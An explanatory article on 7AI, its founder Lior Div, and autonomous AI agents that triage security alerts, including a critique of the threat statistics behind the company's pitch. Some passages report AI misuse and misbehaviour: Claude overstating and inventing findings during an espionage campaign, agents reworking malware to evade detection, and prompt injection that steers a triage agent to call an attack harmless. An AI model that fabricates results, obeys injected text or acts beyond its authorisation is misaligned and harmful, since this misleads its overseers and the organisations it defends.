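# Lior Div, 7AI and the case for autonomous AI agents in security operations

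## Why Lior Div founded 7AI

Lior Div is an Israeli-born security entrepreneur and the chief executive of 7AI, a Boston company that he and Yonatan Striem-Amit founded in February 2024. 7AI sells AI agents to security teams at large organisations. An AI agent is a language model that is given a task and access to tools, and chooses its own next steps. 7AI's agents sort through the warnings that security software produces and investigate the ones that matter, a job that has mostly fallen to junior analysts. Div calls such tasks "non-human work", by which he means necessary, repetitive work that he thinks was never fit for people. In *Hello, World. 7AI Emerges from Stealth. Here We Go*, the post that announced the company, Div (2025) wrote that nobody joins the profession to spend 70% of their time on the same daily tasks.

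Div learned cybersecurity as an attacker. In VentureFizz's *Episode 429*, a 2026 podcast interview, he describes many years as an officer in Unit 8200, which he compares to the American NSA, and then in the Mossad, working on offensive hacking operations in both.

### How a security team handles an alert

An organisation's security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches its systems for attacks and responds to them. The team relies on endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which runs on laptops and servers and records what programs do, and on other tools that monitor email, cloud accounts and logins. When activity matches a pattern that may mean an attack, the tool raises an alert. Most large organisations also copy their logs into a security information and event management (SIEM) system, a central store where analysts search the records and engineers write further detection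 rules.

Suppose the EDR software raises an alert because a Word document on an accountant's laptop has started a command-line program. A tier-one (L1) analyst does the triage, which means deciding whether to close the alert or investigate it. The analyst needs to find out where the document came from, whether the accountant's login has appeared in an unusual country, and whether any other machine has contacted the same outside address as the laptop. The answers often sit in different tools, each with its own way of searching. If the document turns out to be an old invoice template with a harmless macro, the alert is a false positive and the analyst closes it. If not, the case goes to a tier-two analyst, who reconstructs what happened and may cut the laptop off from the network. Tier-three analysts take the hardest cases and hunt for intrusions that no tool has noticed. The mistake everyone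 fears is missing a real attack, either because no tool flagged it or because somebody wrongly closed the alert.

Many teams automate part of this with SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) playbooks. A playbook is a fixed sequence of steps for one type of alert. For a suspicious email, it might look up the sender, check the link against a list of known bad sites and open a ticket. Playbooks work well when the alert resembles the one their author had in mind, but a person has to handle anything unusual. Someone also has to update the playbooks as the tools around them change.

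In an interview with the trade publication CRN, Div described security operations as a "pyramid", a stack that runs from the SIEM through detection and investigation to people watching screens around the clock (Alspach, 2026, *7AI CEO Lior Div On Building Up A ‘Generational Company’*). He expects a single technology, supervised by people, to replace the stack.

### Cybereason

Div founded the endpoint security company Cybereason with Striem-Amit and Yossi Naar in 2012. Its software produces the kind of alerts that 7AI's software sorts. Investors valued Cybereason at roughly $3 billion when it raised $275 million in 2021. The following year it cut around 100 jobs in June and another 200, or 17% of its workforce, in October, according to Calcalist's *SoftBank invests another $100 million in cyber unicorn Cybereason, replaces CEO*.

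That investment came in April 2023 and made the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank the leading shareholder. SoftBank executive Eric Gan took over from Div, who became an adviser. Calcalist, an Israeli business outlet, at first believed that SoftBank had paid about the 2021 price. *Cybereason valuation dropped by over 90% in recent funding round* corrected this later that month, after a Delaware share filing showed that the new shares had sold for over 90% less than in 2021, valuing the company at $300–400 million.

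Div gave a different reason for leaving. He told Calcalist that the chief executive's job had become more operational than entrepreneurial, and that he wanted to make room for someone with experience of running companies that size. He added that Cybereason had met all its sales goals in the last quarter. All of that may be true, and Gan blamed the price on falling markets. Neither article reports that SoftBank asked Div to leave. But Div handed over in the same month that an investor took the largest stake, at about a tenth of the old price, so his preference for entrepreneurial work is unlikely to have been his only reason.

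### The founding argument

Div thought he would retire, but he told CRN's editors, in the interview that Alspach reported, that he painted for two months and could not keep it up. The idea for 7AI came out of a conversation that he and Striem-Amit had with someone from OpenAI, whom he described to the CRN editors as the person releasing ChatGPT to the public and on the podcast as OpenAI's head of product. They had planned to talk for half an hour but talked for three hours. The dates do not quite fit, though his argument does not depend on them. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, five months before Div stepped down, so either the conversation took place some time after the launch or his account gets the timing of his retirement wrong.

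What the two founders wanted to know was how attackers would use generative AI. Their answer became the company's founding argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Generative AI puts abilities that only states used to have into the hands of anyone.
2. Attackers who once moved slowly to avoid notice will therefore attack quickly and in much greater numbers.
3. Security teams already struggle with the present volume, and neither hiring nor another single-purpose tool will close the gap.
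4. So defenders need machines that can investigate as fast as the attackers' machines can attack.

Div acknowledges that this was a bet, telling VentureFizz of the early days, "We did not have any proof". Some outside evidence supported him, at least on staffing. In IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2024* (2024), more than half of breached organisations reported severe shortages of security staff, a problem 26.2% more common than the year before.

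Div's conclusion does not follow from his premises alone. Even if attacks are getting faster and hiring cannot keep up, a company could spend its money on fixing software flaws sooner, on stronger login checks, or on dividing the network so that one stolen password gives access to very little. Fast investigation helps only after an attacker has got in and a tool has detected it. Div would also have to show that defenders lose most of their time on investigation, which evidence about attackers alone cannot establish.

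### The parity window

By early 2026 Div believed that events had proved him right. In *The Cyber AI Parity Window*, Div (2026) argued that AI had also ended an old disadvantage for defenders. States had developed attack tools in secret and used them for years before they became public. The Russian group Turla ran its spying software for six to eight years before researchers exposed it in 2014. By 2014 a Chinese group had copied an American exploit, code that takes advantage of a software flaw, three years before a leak made it public. But AI arrived as a commercial product that attackers and defenders could buy on the same day. Div calls this period of equal access the parity window and expects it to close for defenders who wait.

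His comparison is uneven because Turla's spyware and the American exploit were specific secret weapons, whereas a language model is a general technology. Defenders got earlier general technologies, such as cloud computing, at about the same time as attackers did. Attackers can also still keep secret whatever they build on top of a public model. He is still right, more narrowly, that a company that wants AI for defence no longer has to wait for a leak.

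The essay leans on numbers, and several of them are weaker at the source than in Div's telling. Take phishing, the use of deceptive emails to make people click a link or give up a password. Div writes that AI-generated phishing got 54% of recipients to click, against 12% for "human-written attacks". The figures come from Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, who divided 101 participants among four kinds of email:

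| Emails | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Arbitrary phishing emails (control group) | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by AI, fully automated | 54% |
| Written by AI with a person's help | 56% |

The 12% is the click rate for the control group, which received generic emails, while the human experts and the AI both scored 54%. The large gap in the table is therefore between generic and tailored emails, and *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) cites earlier work in which personalised phishing generally beat untargeted phishing. The samples are also small. If the researchers split the participants evenly, each group had about 25 people, and 54% is thirteen or fourteen clicks.

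Even so, the result supports a different premise of Div's argument from the one he uses it for. Heiding and colleagues built a tool that gathered information about each target and wrote the email without human help. A criminal with no talent for writing could therefore get an expert's results, which is close to what Div predicted in 2024 about abilities spreading. On these numbers, though, the AI did not write better bait than a skilled human.

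Div's figures on the benefits of defensive AI have a similar problem. He reports that breaches cost organisations that used AI and automation extensively $3.84 million on average, against $5.72 million for those that used none, and that the extensive users dealt with breaches 98 days faster. These numbers were already old in February 2026. They come from IBM's 2024 edition, which covers breaches between March 2023 and February 2024, and SC Magazine reported the 98 days at the time. IBM calls the relationship a correlation, although it also uses the word "savings". It acknowledges that its sampling was not scientific, so margins of error do not apply. It also believes that its sample leaned towards organisations with mature security programmes, and it cannot tell how far omitted factors explain the results. For example, a well-run company may buy more automation and also keep better backups,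 and the backups might explain the lower costs.

The 2024 category "security AI and automation" also covered far more than agents that investigate alerts, and only one organisation in five had any generative AI security tool. The pattern has held since then. For the 2026 edition, eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* gives a difference of $1.93 million and 65 days, but this is the same kind of evidence from the same survey.

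Div's best argument for automated triage in the essay is about speed. He cites the security company CrowdStrike, which put the average "breakout time", the time an intruder takes to get from the first compromised machine to others, at 29 minutes in 2025. The fastest case took 27 seconds. If an alert waits an hour in a tier-one analyst's queue, a typical intruder has already reached other machines before anyone reads it. The argument holds whether or not the intruder used AI.

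CrowdStrike also reports an 89% rise in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries", but this figure needs careful reading. The phrase describes the attacker, so a gang that starts using a chatbot to draft emails could count as one without changing much else. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that most of these attacks relied on existing methods, which AI made faster and cheaper. On that reading, AI most helps mid-level groups, which are skilled enough to catch its mistakes but were previously short of labour.

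Div gives most weight to a case from November 2025. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had caught a group using Claude to break into organisations, and believed the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose targets and approved the main steps. Div repeats this estimate but leaves out that Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions among roughly 30 targets. He also leaves out that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported stolen passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery. The attackers had to check everything it reported, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

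Outsiders also doubted the 80-90% figure, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. The attackers were a well-resourced, state-backed group, so the case could not show that ordinary criminals had gained a state's abilities. It suggested that they might have, though, because the group overwhelmingly used free, publicly available hacking tools, with Claude operating them.

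### Attacks during 2026

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which appeared after Div's essay, provides better evidence for his premise. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and scores each by how much the AI had contributed and how much harm it could do. The share at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though the researchers say better detection may explain part of the rise. Most of these people still used AI to prepare for attacks. About 69% used it to develop tools such as malware, and only 6.5% used it to move through a network they had already entered. 7AI's pitch assumes an autonomous intruder that moves quickly from machine to machine, but such intruders were rare in this group up to the spring of 2026.

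Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported that the working method of the 2025 espionage campaign had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, including lone individuals. One Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products could detect its malware and to rebuild the malware until they could not. An affiliate of the criminal collective ShinyHunters stole more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another case, an intruder went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. None of the hacking cases involved Anthropic's most capable models.

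CSIS had called autonomous attacks "largely aspirational" before these cases came out, and that judgement now looks dated. Anthropic warns that it picked the most notable cases and that they are not typical misuse. They show that a lone criminal can now run a campaign that once took a skilled team, but not how many do. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) reports a 56% rise in AI-enabled breaches on the year before, based on 602 organisations that had suffered breaches up to February 2026. Those AI-enabled breaches mostly involved deepfake impersonation and malware, so the figures are weak evidence of how often agents attack on their own.

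In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it judged the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for general release. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen benchmarks and estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. Those benchmarks mostly measure how well a model can exploit flaws, and Epoch AI thought the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Companies with access reported far more flaws than before, but they had also received large sums in credits to look for them, and earlier models were already good at the task. In curl, a heavily checked piece of free software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. *Our evaluation of Claude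 Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, reported a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks.

This supports Div's first premise but complicates his conclusion. Epoch AI inferred that organisations would have to repair flaws much faster, which is a different job from investigating alerts. Reports of flaws in Microsoft's products have risen ninefold since advanced AI models came into use in the field, according to *“Attack Factories” Instead of Hackers* (Kahan, 2026), an interview with a senior Microsoft security executive. Among the organisations that IBM surveyed, more than half already used agents to detect and contain threats, while only 18% used them to manage known flaws. Given those two figures, a security chief might well spend any additional money on repairs. Div could reply that flaws nobody repairs in time lead to intrusions,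 which generate alerts.

### The defender's window

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Forlini, *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). The next month, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in *The Defender's Window* that defenders had a few months to act. OpenAI had been releasing its hacking-related capabilities only to trusted defenders, but models that anyone can download were close behind, and he expected a powerful one at the end of August. Over 100 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, then signed an open letter about a "narrowing window" (Coker, *Window to Tackle Surge in AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks Narrowing*, 2026), and several of them sell the remedy it recommends.

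Div replied to Brockman within a day. In 7AI's *OpenAI Put a Timer on the Defender's Window*, he links the parity window and the defender's window, treating the first as the opportunity and the second as the deadline. The two ideas are less alike than he suggests, because parity means that both sides have the same tools, while Brockman was describing a head start for chosen defenders that would shrink as the downloadable models caught up. A company outside the trusted programmes did not have that head start, and perhaps did not have much time.

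August ended without a collapse. In October, the headline of an interview with Div quoted him saying businesses were "not crushed yet". By November, there were signs of strain among the people who respond to attacks. *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge* (Hogg, 2026) describes a man who spent a weekend taking calls from companies under AI-enabled attack and found that the specialist response firms he rang were already full. This is an anecdote, but it fits the shortage of people that Div's argument predicts.

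Div found the deadline less valuable than the statement in Brockman's essay that AI now sorts almost all of OpenAI's initial security alerts before a person sees them. For Div, this settled whether the technology was ready. A much-attacked company's trust in AI for triage is useful evidence, but Brockman gave no error rate, and few companies have OpenAI's engineers or its access to models. He also kept people responsible for the decisions with the greatest impact.

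His advice to everyone else was, "Do not begin by trying to build an autonomous security operations center." He would start an agent on resolved alerts, with read-only access and a person making every decision, and only later let it close narrowly defined false positives by itself. Div accepts this as a first step but says his customers have gone well beyond it. He also concedes that attackers can take risks with AI while defenders have to answer for each conclusion an agent reaches, so defenders can adopt agents only as fast as they come to trust them. Div says senior analysts at first re-ran the agents' investigations step by step, looking for a mistake that would justify their doubts, and handed over more work only after weeks of not finding one.

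## How 7AI's agents investigate an alert

The investigations those analysts re-ran follow a sequence that Div published when 7AI launched in February 2025:

1. Agents work out what kind of threat the alert concerns, such as a problem with email, a cloud account, a login or a laptop, and dispatch specialist agents to match.
2. The specialists query different data sources in parallel, each looking into one part of the case.
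3. The system combines their findings into a conclusion for an analyst, a ticketing system or a playbook. Where relevant, more agents work out the "blast radius", meaning how far the damage reaches.
4. Company policies and people's roles inform the conclusion.

Div lists company knowledge last, but the agents need it by the third step, because the same login can be routine for one employee and suspicious for another.

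Intezer, a competitor, says in its buyer's guide *7AI capabilities, limitations, and 9 alternatives worth evaluating* that 7AI's platform groups related alerts before triage, so hundreds of login alerts may be traced to one attacker trying common passwords on many accounts. The guide also lists six possible verdicts: malicious, suspicious, recommended for review, acceptable risk, mitigated and benign. An agent with too little evidence can therefore recommend a review instead of guessing.

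### Why there are so many agents

By December 2025 the platform had more than 40 agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *7AI raises $130M to automate cybersecurity investigations with AI agents* (2025). Div compares them to a team of experts. He says little more to justify dividing the work among them, but there are good engineering reasons to do so. An agent that only checks login records needs short instructions and access to one system. Engineers can test it separately, and it can work while other agents search elsewhere.

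The split also has a drawback, because each agent sees only part of the case. The agent checking a laptop may leave out an odd program because it does not know that the owner's account has just signed in from another country. 7AI's *Building a foundation for AI in security* (2026) describes a later design in which all the agents read from and write to a "Context Graph", a record of what is normal and abnormal in that customer's systems. 7AI's engineers set it up, and each investigation adds to it.

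### A salesperson signs in through a VPN

In an announcement, 7AI (2025) used virtual private networks (VPNs) to explain company knowledge. A VPN sends a person's internet traffic through the provider's servers, so a login can appear to come from wherever the server is. If a salesperson signs in through a provider the company allows and passes multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone), the login is normal. If the same person used a different provider, the login would be suspicious.

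7AI's example gives only those two outcomes. The agents and lookups below illustrate how the four steps could produce them. Suppose the salesperson works in Boston and the login system raises an alert about a sign-in from Amsterdam.

| Agent | What it looks up | What it passes on | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | The alert's type, user and address | A login alert about a salesperson in a new country | A malware alert from the same laptop |
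| Address | Who owns the Amsterdam address | It belongs to VPN provider A | It belongs to a rented server |
| Login | The login system's records | Second proof accepted, usual laptop | A new device, or many failed attempts |
| Device | EDR records from the laptop | Provider A's program was running | No VPN was running |
| Activity | Email and file logs after the login | The user read email and opened a price list | A new rule forwarding email outside the company |
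| Company knowledge | Stored policies and roles | Sales staff may use provider A | No approval for this provider |

On these findings, the system would mark the alert benign and close it. If the address belonged to provider B, which the company has not approved, it would mark the alert suspicious even if the other findings were the same. The follow-up agents would then check which files the account had opened and whether anyone else had signed in from that address. The explanation might still be innocent, because salespeople in hotels use personal VPNs. The next step could be to phone the salesperson.

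The approved provider should count for less than 7AI's short example suggests, because an attacker can also subscribe to provider A. The second proof of identity doesn't help much either against someone who has stolen a login token, as the ShinyHunters affiliate did, because the token shows that the real user has already passed the check. The laptop's own records are better evidence in the example, since a thief in another country would not normally be using the salesperson's machine.

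### Choosing the next query

An agent using what 7AI calls "dynamic reasoning" chooses its next query after seeing the last result, rather than following a fixed playbook. AI agents generally do this in a loop. The language model receives its task, a list of tools and the results so far, and writes a query. Ordinary software runs the query and adds the output to the results, and the loop repeats until the model writes a conclusion.

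In the provider B case, an agent might check who else signed in from the Amsterdam address and find two people in finance. It would then have a reason to search for an email that all three had received, and might find one with a link to a fake login page. Nobody would have needed to write a playbook connecting VPN alerts to email. In 7AI's announcement, Yonatan Striem-Amit, the company's technology chief, described the benefit as following unexpected leads.

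This freedom makes the agents harder to test. An engineer can check a playbook before using it because it always takes the same path. An agent may investigate two identical alerts differently, and may stop a query too early in one of them. 7AI has since added a "Skills" feature that restores some of the predictability by letting a security team write down how it wants certain cases handled. In *Announcing Threat Hunt and Skills*, Burke (2026) gives the example of a contractor's login from an unmanaged part of the network, which an analyst would treat differently from an executive's login on a company laptop.

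### Acting on the verdict

7AI's 2025 announcement also introduced autonomous remediation, in which agents contain an attack themselves. The customer writes authorisation policies for what the agents may do, such as isolating a compromised machine or blocking traffic. The likely steps for the suspicious VPN login appear in 7AI's *Every investigation, driven to a resolution*: end the session, reset the password and, if necessary, isolate the laptop. A cautious company might let agents end a salesperson's session immediately but require human approval before they lock out the finance director.

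Customers can also build response workflows in a visual editor, with if/else branches and loops. These look a lot like the SOAR playbooks that 7AI criticises. Fixed rules are probably sensible for responses, because a wrong action can stop people working, which is worse than the few seconds lost to a wrong query. The agents can still investigate freely while acting only within rules set in advance.

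### Leaving the data where it is

The six lookups in the VPN example draw on several systems. Copying all their logs into a SIEM is expensive because the price usually depends on how much data comes in and how long the customer keeps it, so companies leave out some logs or delete them early. Striem-Amit told Pandagle, in *Inside the Innovation-First Mindset That Gives Attackers the Speed*, that an AI agent can "go to the data" instead.

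7AI calls this a federated SIEM. According to 7AI's *What is a federated SIEM?*, the software connects to each system and translates different labels for the same thing, such as "principal" in one product and "account" in another, into a shared one. It can then send one query to every system and combine the results.

Div argues for this on the basis of cost. In the interview Alspach reported for CRN, Div said customers start to ask why they pay so much to keep data in Splunk, Cisco's SIEM, when Amazon's S3 cloud storage costs less. He said they can spend the difference on security and become much more secure for the same total cost.

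The saving is plausible for a company that pays to store the same logs twice. 7AI's explainer says the saving is real but depends on how much duplication a company has and chooses to remove. Whether the customer ends up more secure depends on what 7AI charges and how well its agents work. Intezer points out that every investigation uses a language model, so costs rise with the number of alerts. Intezer benefits from this argument because it charges by the number of devices, but buyers still have reason to ask how their bill would change if alerts doubled.

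The contrast with Splunk has also narrowed. In June, four months before Div's interview, Lialias (2026) announced in *Accelerating the Agentic Enterprise* that Splunk was expanding its own search of data held elsewhere and adding a cheaper data store.

Leaving data in place can also cause delays. A search across many systems is only as fast as the slowest one, and 7AI acknowledges that most teams therefore keep a central store alongside the federated one. Delays matter more for raising alerts. According to 7AI's *Detection shouldn’t depend on where you store*, detection rules check logs that 7AI collects as they arrive, but run as scheduled queries on data the customer keeps. If a rule ran once an hour, it could raise an alert almost an hour late, and by then the average intruder in CrowdStrike's data would have reached other machines. Logs that may reveal an intrusion in progress are therefore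 poorly suited to the cheapest storage.

### The 2026 expansion

Writing detection rules was a change of direction for 7AI. *The Agentic Security Revolution*, an early 7AI white paper, said 7AI's agents would work on alerts from a company's existing tools without replacing those tools. In CRN's *How 7AI Is Rebuilding The SOC Around Agentic AI* (2026), Div said 7AI would go from being an "investigation-only company" to one that could "detect, investigate, respond and hunt", and he was aiming for early June. 7AI had announced autonomous remediation the previous summer, so "investigation-only" understated what the existing product could do, at least on paper.

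On 1 June, 7AI (2026) launched Skills and two hunting products. With Threat Hunt, an analyst describes a suspected attack technique in ordinary language, and the software writes a plan, searches the customer's data and reports what it finds. Threat Intel Hunt uses outside reports about attackers and opens an investigation when one appears relevant to the customer. In July, 7AI launched its federated SIEM and 7AI Build, a set of tools that customers and partners can use to make their own agents and services, according to MSSP Alert's *7AI launches federated SIEM and tools for building agentic security services* (2026).

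It is less clear how many customers can use the SIEM. 7AI describes it as launched, while Intezer's undated guide says it is still with design partners, the early customers who help a company develop a product. Intezer has a reason to make 7AI look unfinished, and the guide may be out of date. Anyone planning to replace a SIEM with 7AI's should ask to speak to a company that has already done so.

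### Where an investigation can fail

If an attack raises no alert, the four steps never begin. They also don't begin if the alert comes from a source the customer has excluded, because 7AI promises to investigate every alert only within the scope the customer sets. A system that isn't connected to the platform is also a blind spot, according to 7AI's explainer on federated SIEMs.

7AI's answer is hunting, and its main evidence is a case it calls CRXfiltrate. The company's researchers found a backdoor that ran code through Chrome extensions. It had operated across roughly 60 domains for sixteen months without appearing in any public threat feed. By 7AI's account, Threat Hunt began searching customers' systems for it once the researchers understood the technique. The case therefore supports the claim that agents can search quickly when someone knows what to look for, but it is weaker evidence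 that they would have found the backdoor unprompted.

Company knowledge can also be missing or out of date. Suppose the company in the VPN example drops provider A in March and nobody tells 7AI. The agents will keep treating provider A's addresses as approved, so an attacker using one will look more like a salesperson. 7AI's *The context only your team has* says the platform records who added each fact and how many investigations have used it, so that customers can retire facts that are of little use. But a frequently used fact can still be wrong. An outdated approval that helps close fifty alerts a week would look very useful by this measure.

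The platform also suggests new facts when the same user, file or domain keeps appearing, and shows the earlier verdicts to the person who decides whether to add each fact. If those verdicts were wrong and the person approved the fact without checking them, the mistake would carry over into later investigations. Zachary Kilpatrick, who runs 7AI's partnerships, told MSSP Alert that the company judges its context by results, such as whether false positives fall and whether analysts agree with the reasoning. Analysts' agreement is the better test, because false positives can also appear to fall when agents wrongly close alerts about real attacks.

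Attackers can write some of the text the agents read, such as emails, file names and web addresses. Because a language model takes in evidence and instructions as the same kind of text, an attacker can hide wording in an email that steers the model towards judging an alert harmless, a technique called prompt injection. Striem-Amit named "adversarial input" among the risks of defensive agents in his interview with Pandagle, but did not say how 7AI deals with it. Giving each agent a narrow job should limit the damage, provided that the agent reading email cannot change accounts, but a false finding can still reach the agent that writes the verdict.

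7AI's most general safeguard is the record it keeps. According to 7AI's *Every alert, investigated to conclusion*, an analyst can open any step to see the agent's task, the exact query, the response and the reason for the conclusion. The query and response are the most useful parts, because an analyst can run the query again and compare the answers. The stated reason is model-generated text, which can sound convincing even when the conclusion is wrong. The record helps only if somebody reads it, and nobody is likely to read many of the thousands of investigations that end in "benign". A company could therefore re-check a random sample of closed alerts every week.

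A wrong action does harm before anyone reads the record of it. If an agent isolates the server that takes customers' orders, the company loses sales whether or not there was an attack. An attacker who learned what triggers the response could cause the outage deliberately. The security group OWASP moved "excessive agency" from sixth place to third in its 2026 list of the main risks of AI applications, according to 7ASecurity's *OWASP AI Top 10 2026* (2026). Excessive agency means giving an AI system more power than its task needs. The 2026 list was the first that OWASP based partly on real incidents.

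7AI's protections here are its authorisation policy, approval steps and a log of every action. The policy matters most, since a log only helps explain an outage afterwards. Adam Fletcher, security chief at the investment firm Blackstone, a 7AI customer and investor, discussed the limits with Div on stage in August. According to 7AI's *Black Hat 2026* (2026), he said that fully autonomous remediation was not ready yet, though he expected it to come.

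## How the agents differ from AI-assisted tools, and what people still do

Fletcher and Div were discussing how much an agent should do alone. Div also uses this to distinguish 7AI from earlier AI tools. In its launch release, 7AI said its agents were unlike "AI SOC analysts, chatbots, or co-pilots" because they do repetitive security work autonomously. A year later, in the parity window essay, Div rejected "AI-assisted" security, by which he meant software that writes summaries or suggests next steps. He wants agents that carry out the investigation.

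A copilot is a chatbot inside a security product. In the case of the Boston salesperson who appeared to sign in from Amsterdam, an analyst might ask a copilot to summarise the alert and write a search for other logins from that address. The analyst would then run the search, read the results and decide what to look for next. An agent would continue the investigation by itself. A SOAR playbook would also run by itself, but it could only follow the steps its author had set.

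| | SOAR playbook | Copilot | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the next step? | The playbook's author, in advance | The analyst, sometimes from the copilot's suggestions | The agent, after reading the last result |
| Who reaches the verdict? | A fixed rule in simple cases, otherwise an analyst | The analyst | The agent, though an analyst may review it |
| Who carries out the response? | The playbook, if its author included the action | The analyst | The agent, within the customer's policy, or a person |

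Playbooks could already reach some verdicts and respond without a person, for example by closing simple alerts and blocking senders. Agents are new because they can investigate without anyone having to work out the steps in advance.

### A break or a matter of degree

Div was already selling AI at Cybereason, so a good part of 7AI's pitch is older than 7AI. *Meet the Humble CEO Who Wants to Build the Biggest Cybersecurity Company* (Hackett and Pressman, 2019) reports that a SoftBank executive praised Cybereason's "A.I.-driven technology" in 2019. Div compared the product to Facebook's map of friendships, except that it used machine learning to map how the devices on a company's network were related. By the time he stepped down, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity platform provider Cybereason raises $100M from SoftBank* (2023), Cybereason was offering an "automated EDR platform" that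 combined separate pieces of evidence into a complete picture of an attack.

Cybereason's models searched for anomalies in the data its platform collected. A language model can also read an email or a travel policy, write a query in another product's search language, and use the answer to decide where to look next. The research firm S&P Global (2025) made a similar distinction between the copilots already in security products and the new agents, which it said could reason, make independent decisions, use tools and act on what they found.

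Like Div, the research firm Gartner treats assistants and agents as separate categories in its 2026 "Hype Cycle", a yearly chart of how expectations about new technologies rise and fall. According to Dropzone AI, a competitor of 7AI, Gartner places assistants on the decline into disillusionment and agents at the "Peak of Inflated Expectations". Gartner calls the autonomous capabilities that buyers now expect "unproven, yet limited".

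7AI is harder to distinguish from the "AI SOC analysts" mentioned in its launch release. At the time, 7AI complained that rules-based AI tools could not take a company's policies and people's roles into account. But by August 2025 Gartner had listed 7AI as a sample vendor of "AI SOC agents", according to TechIntelPro's *7ai unveils dynamic agentic security platform at black hat 2025*. 7AI now promotes a Gartner report on that category, and the summary on its *Innovation Insight* page describes the agents as assisting human operators.

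Microsoft, Google and CrowdStrike also offer security agents. Torq, another competitor, launched its first in 2023, before 7AI existed, according to *Torq CEO On Agentic SOC* (Alspach, 2026). Fairfield (2026) reported in *Blackpoint Cyber CEO Says New AI SOC Agent Marks Next Evolution* that Blackpoint Cyber's new agent can detect and contain an attack on a Microsoft 365 or Google Workspace account in as little as 21 seconds. In the October interview that Alspach reported, Div said 7AI builds everything around AI and does not "bolt" it onto an older product. That may well help 7AI add features faster, but it does not make its agents a different kind of tool from Torq's.

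Even the distinction between agents and copilots depends on the customer's settings. In 7AI's reply to Brockman, Div accepted as a first step an agent that "summarizes evidence and recommends while people decide", which is close to what he had dismissed in February as merely AI-assisted. The remaining difference is that the agent runs the investigation. As trust grows, the customer can change who reaches the verdict and who acts on it.

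### Replacing tasks and replacing jobs

In the launch post, Div predicted that vendors would promise to replace L1 analysts with AI, and wrote, "We think that's wrong." He wanted agents to take over the "non-human work" so that people could hunt for intruders and handle complex investigations. In October, he told CRN that anyone who hears him saying "we don't need people" has misunderstood.

7AI's marketing is less consistent about whether its agents replace analysts. On a sales page, 7AI quotes The Wall Street Journal's description of it as "a startup replacing human cybersecurity analysts with AI 'agents'", then promises further down, "Not replacing analysts—elevating them." In its early white paper, 7AI offered investigation and response "without human intervention", but also said this would free analysts for higher-level work.

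Div can reconcile most of this by saying that agents replace tasks, not jobs, but a tier-one analyst's job consists largely of those tasks. If agents took over four-fifths of the work of a five-person tier-one team, the customer could, with the same software, give all five people better work or keep only one of them. Div does not control which the customer chooses.

7AI's customers talk more about saving time than about jobs. On 7AI's sales page, the security chief of the IT services company DXC reports a large cut in the time tier-one analysts spend. Kyle Kurdziolek, another customer's head of security, says that AI now handles routine triage so that his team can do creative and strategic work. 7AI summarizes the result at Duck Creek, an insurance software company, as "Replaced Tier 1 SOC functions", but the quotation from Duck Creek's security chief does not mention staff. 7AI chose these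 testimonials, and none gives the size of the team before and after.

A company can also use agents instead of creating new jobs. In May 2026, 7AI launched a managed service in which its engineers oversee agents that typically finish investigations without a person. Customers do not need to build or expand an internal operations team, according to SiliconANGLE's *7AI launches PLAID ELITE fully managed agentic security operations service* (2026).

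In *AI SOCs Will Still Need SOC Analysts, Security Vendors Say* (Poireault, 2026), Patricia Titus of Abnormal AI, which sells AI email security, says her team no longer needed to hire five full-time tier-one staff after adopting the company's own product. Existing employees moved up to the hardest investigations, and university interns took on the remaining tier-one work. The change benefited existing staff but meant five fewer permanent entry-level hires.

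Gartner expects that by 2027, 90% of successful AI projects in cybersecurity will automate tasks or support existing processes rather than replace roles, according to the security vendor Strike48 (2026). But in a report from May, which Strike48 also promotes, Gartner says the "L1 triage analyst" role is being absorbed into the work of validating cases that AI has handled. Gartner also expects security operations teams to have 50% more engineers than analysts by 2028. Div is right that his agents replace tasks, but tier one will probably shrink even at companies that lay nobody off.

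### How agents earn autonomy

Div's account of how customers hand over work, in 7AI's reply to Brockman, has five stages:

1. Analysts re-run the agents' investigations and look for mistakes.
2. The team compares the agents' verdicts with those of its best analysts, and gives the agents more freedom as the agreement rate rises.
3. The team turns on automated fixes for cases where the evidence is unambiguous.
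4. Agents study past investigations and recommend changes to the detection rules, to widen coverage and reduce false positives.
5. The team sets agents to hunt for threats.

Div expected large companies to need years before they trusted autonomous investigation, and says it took months.

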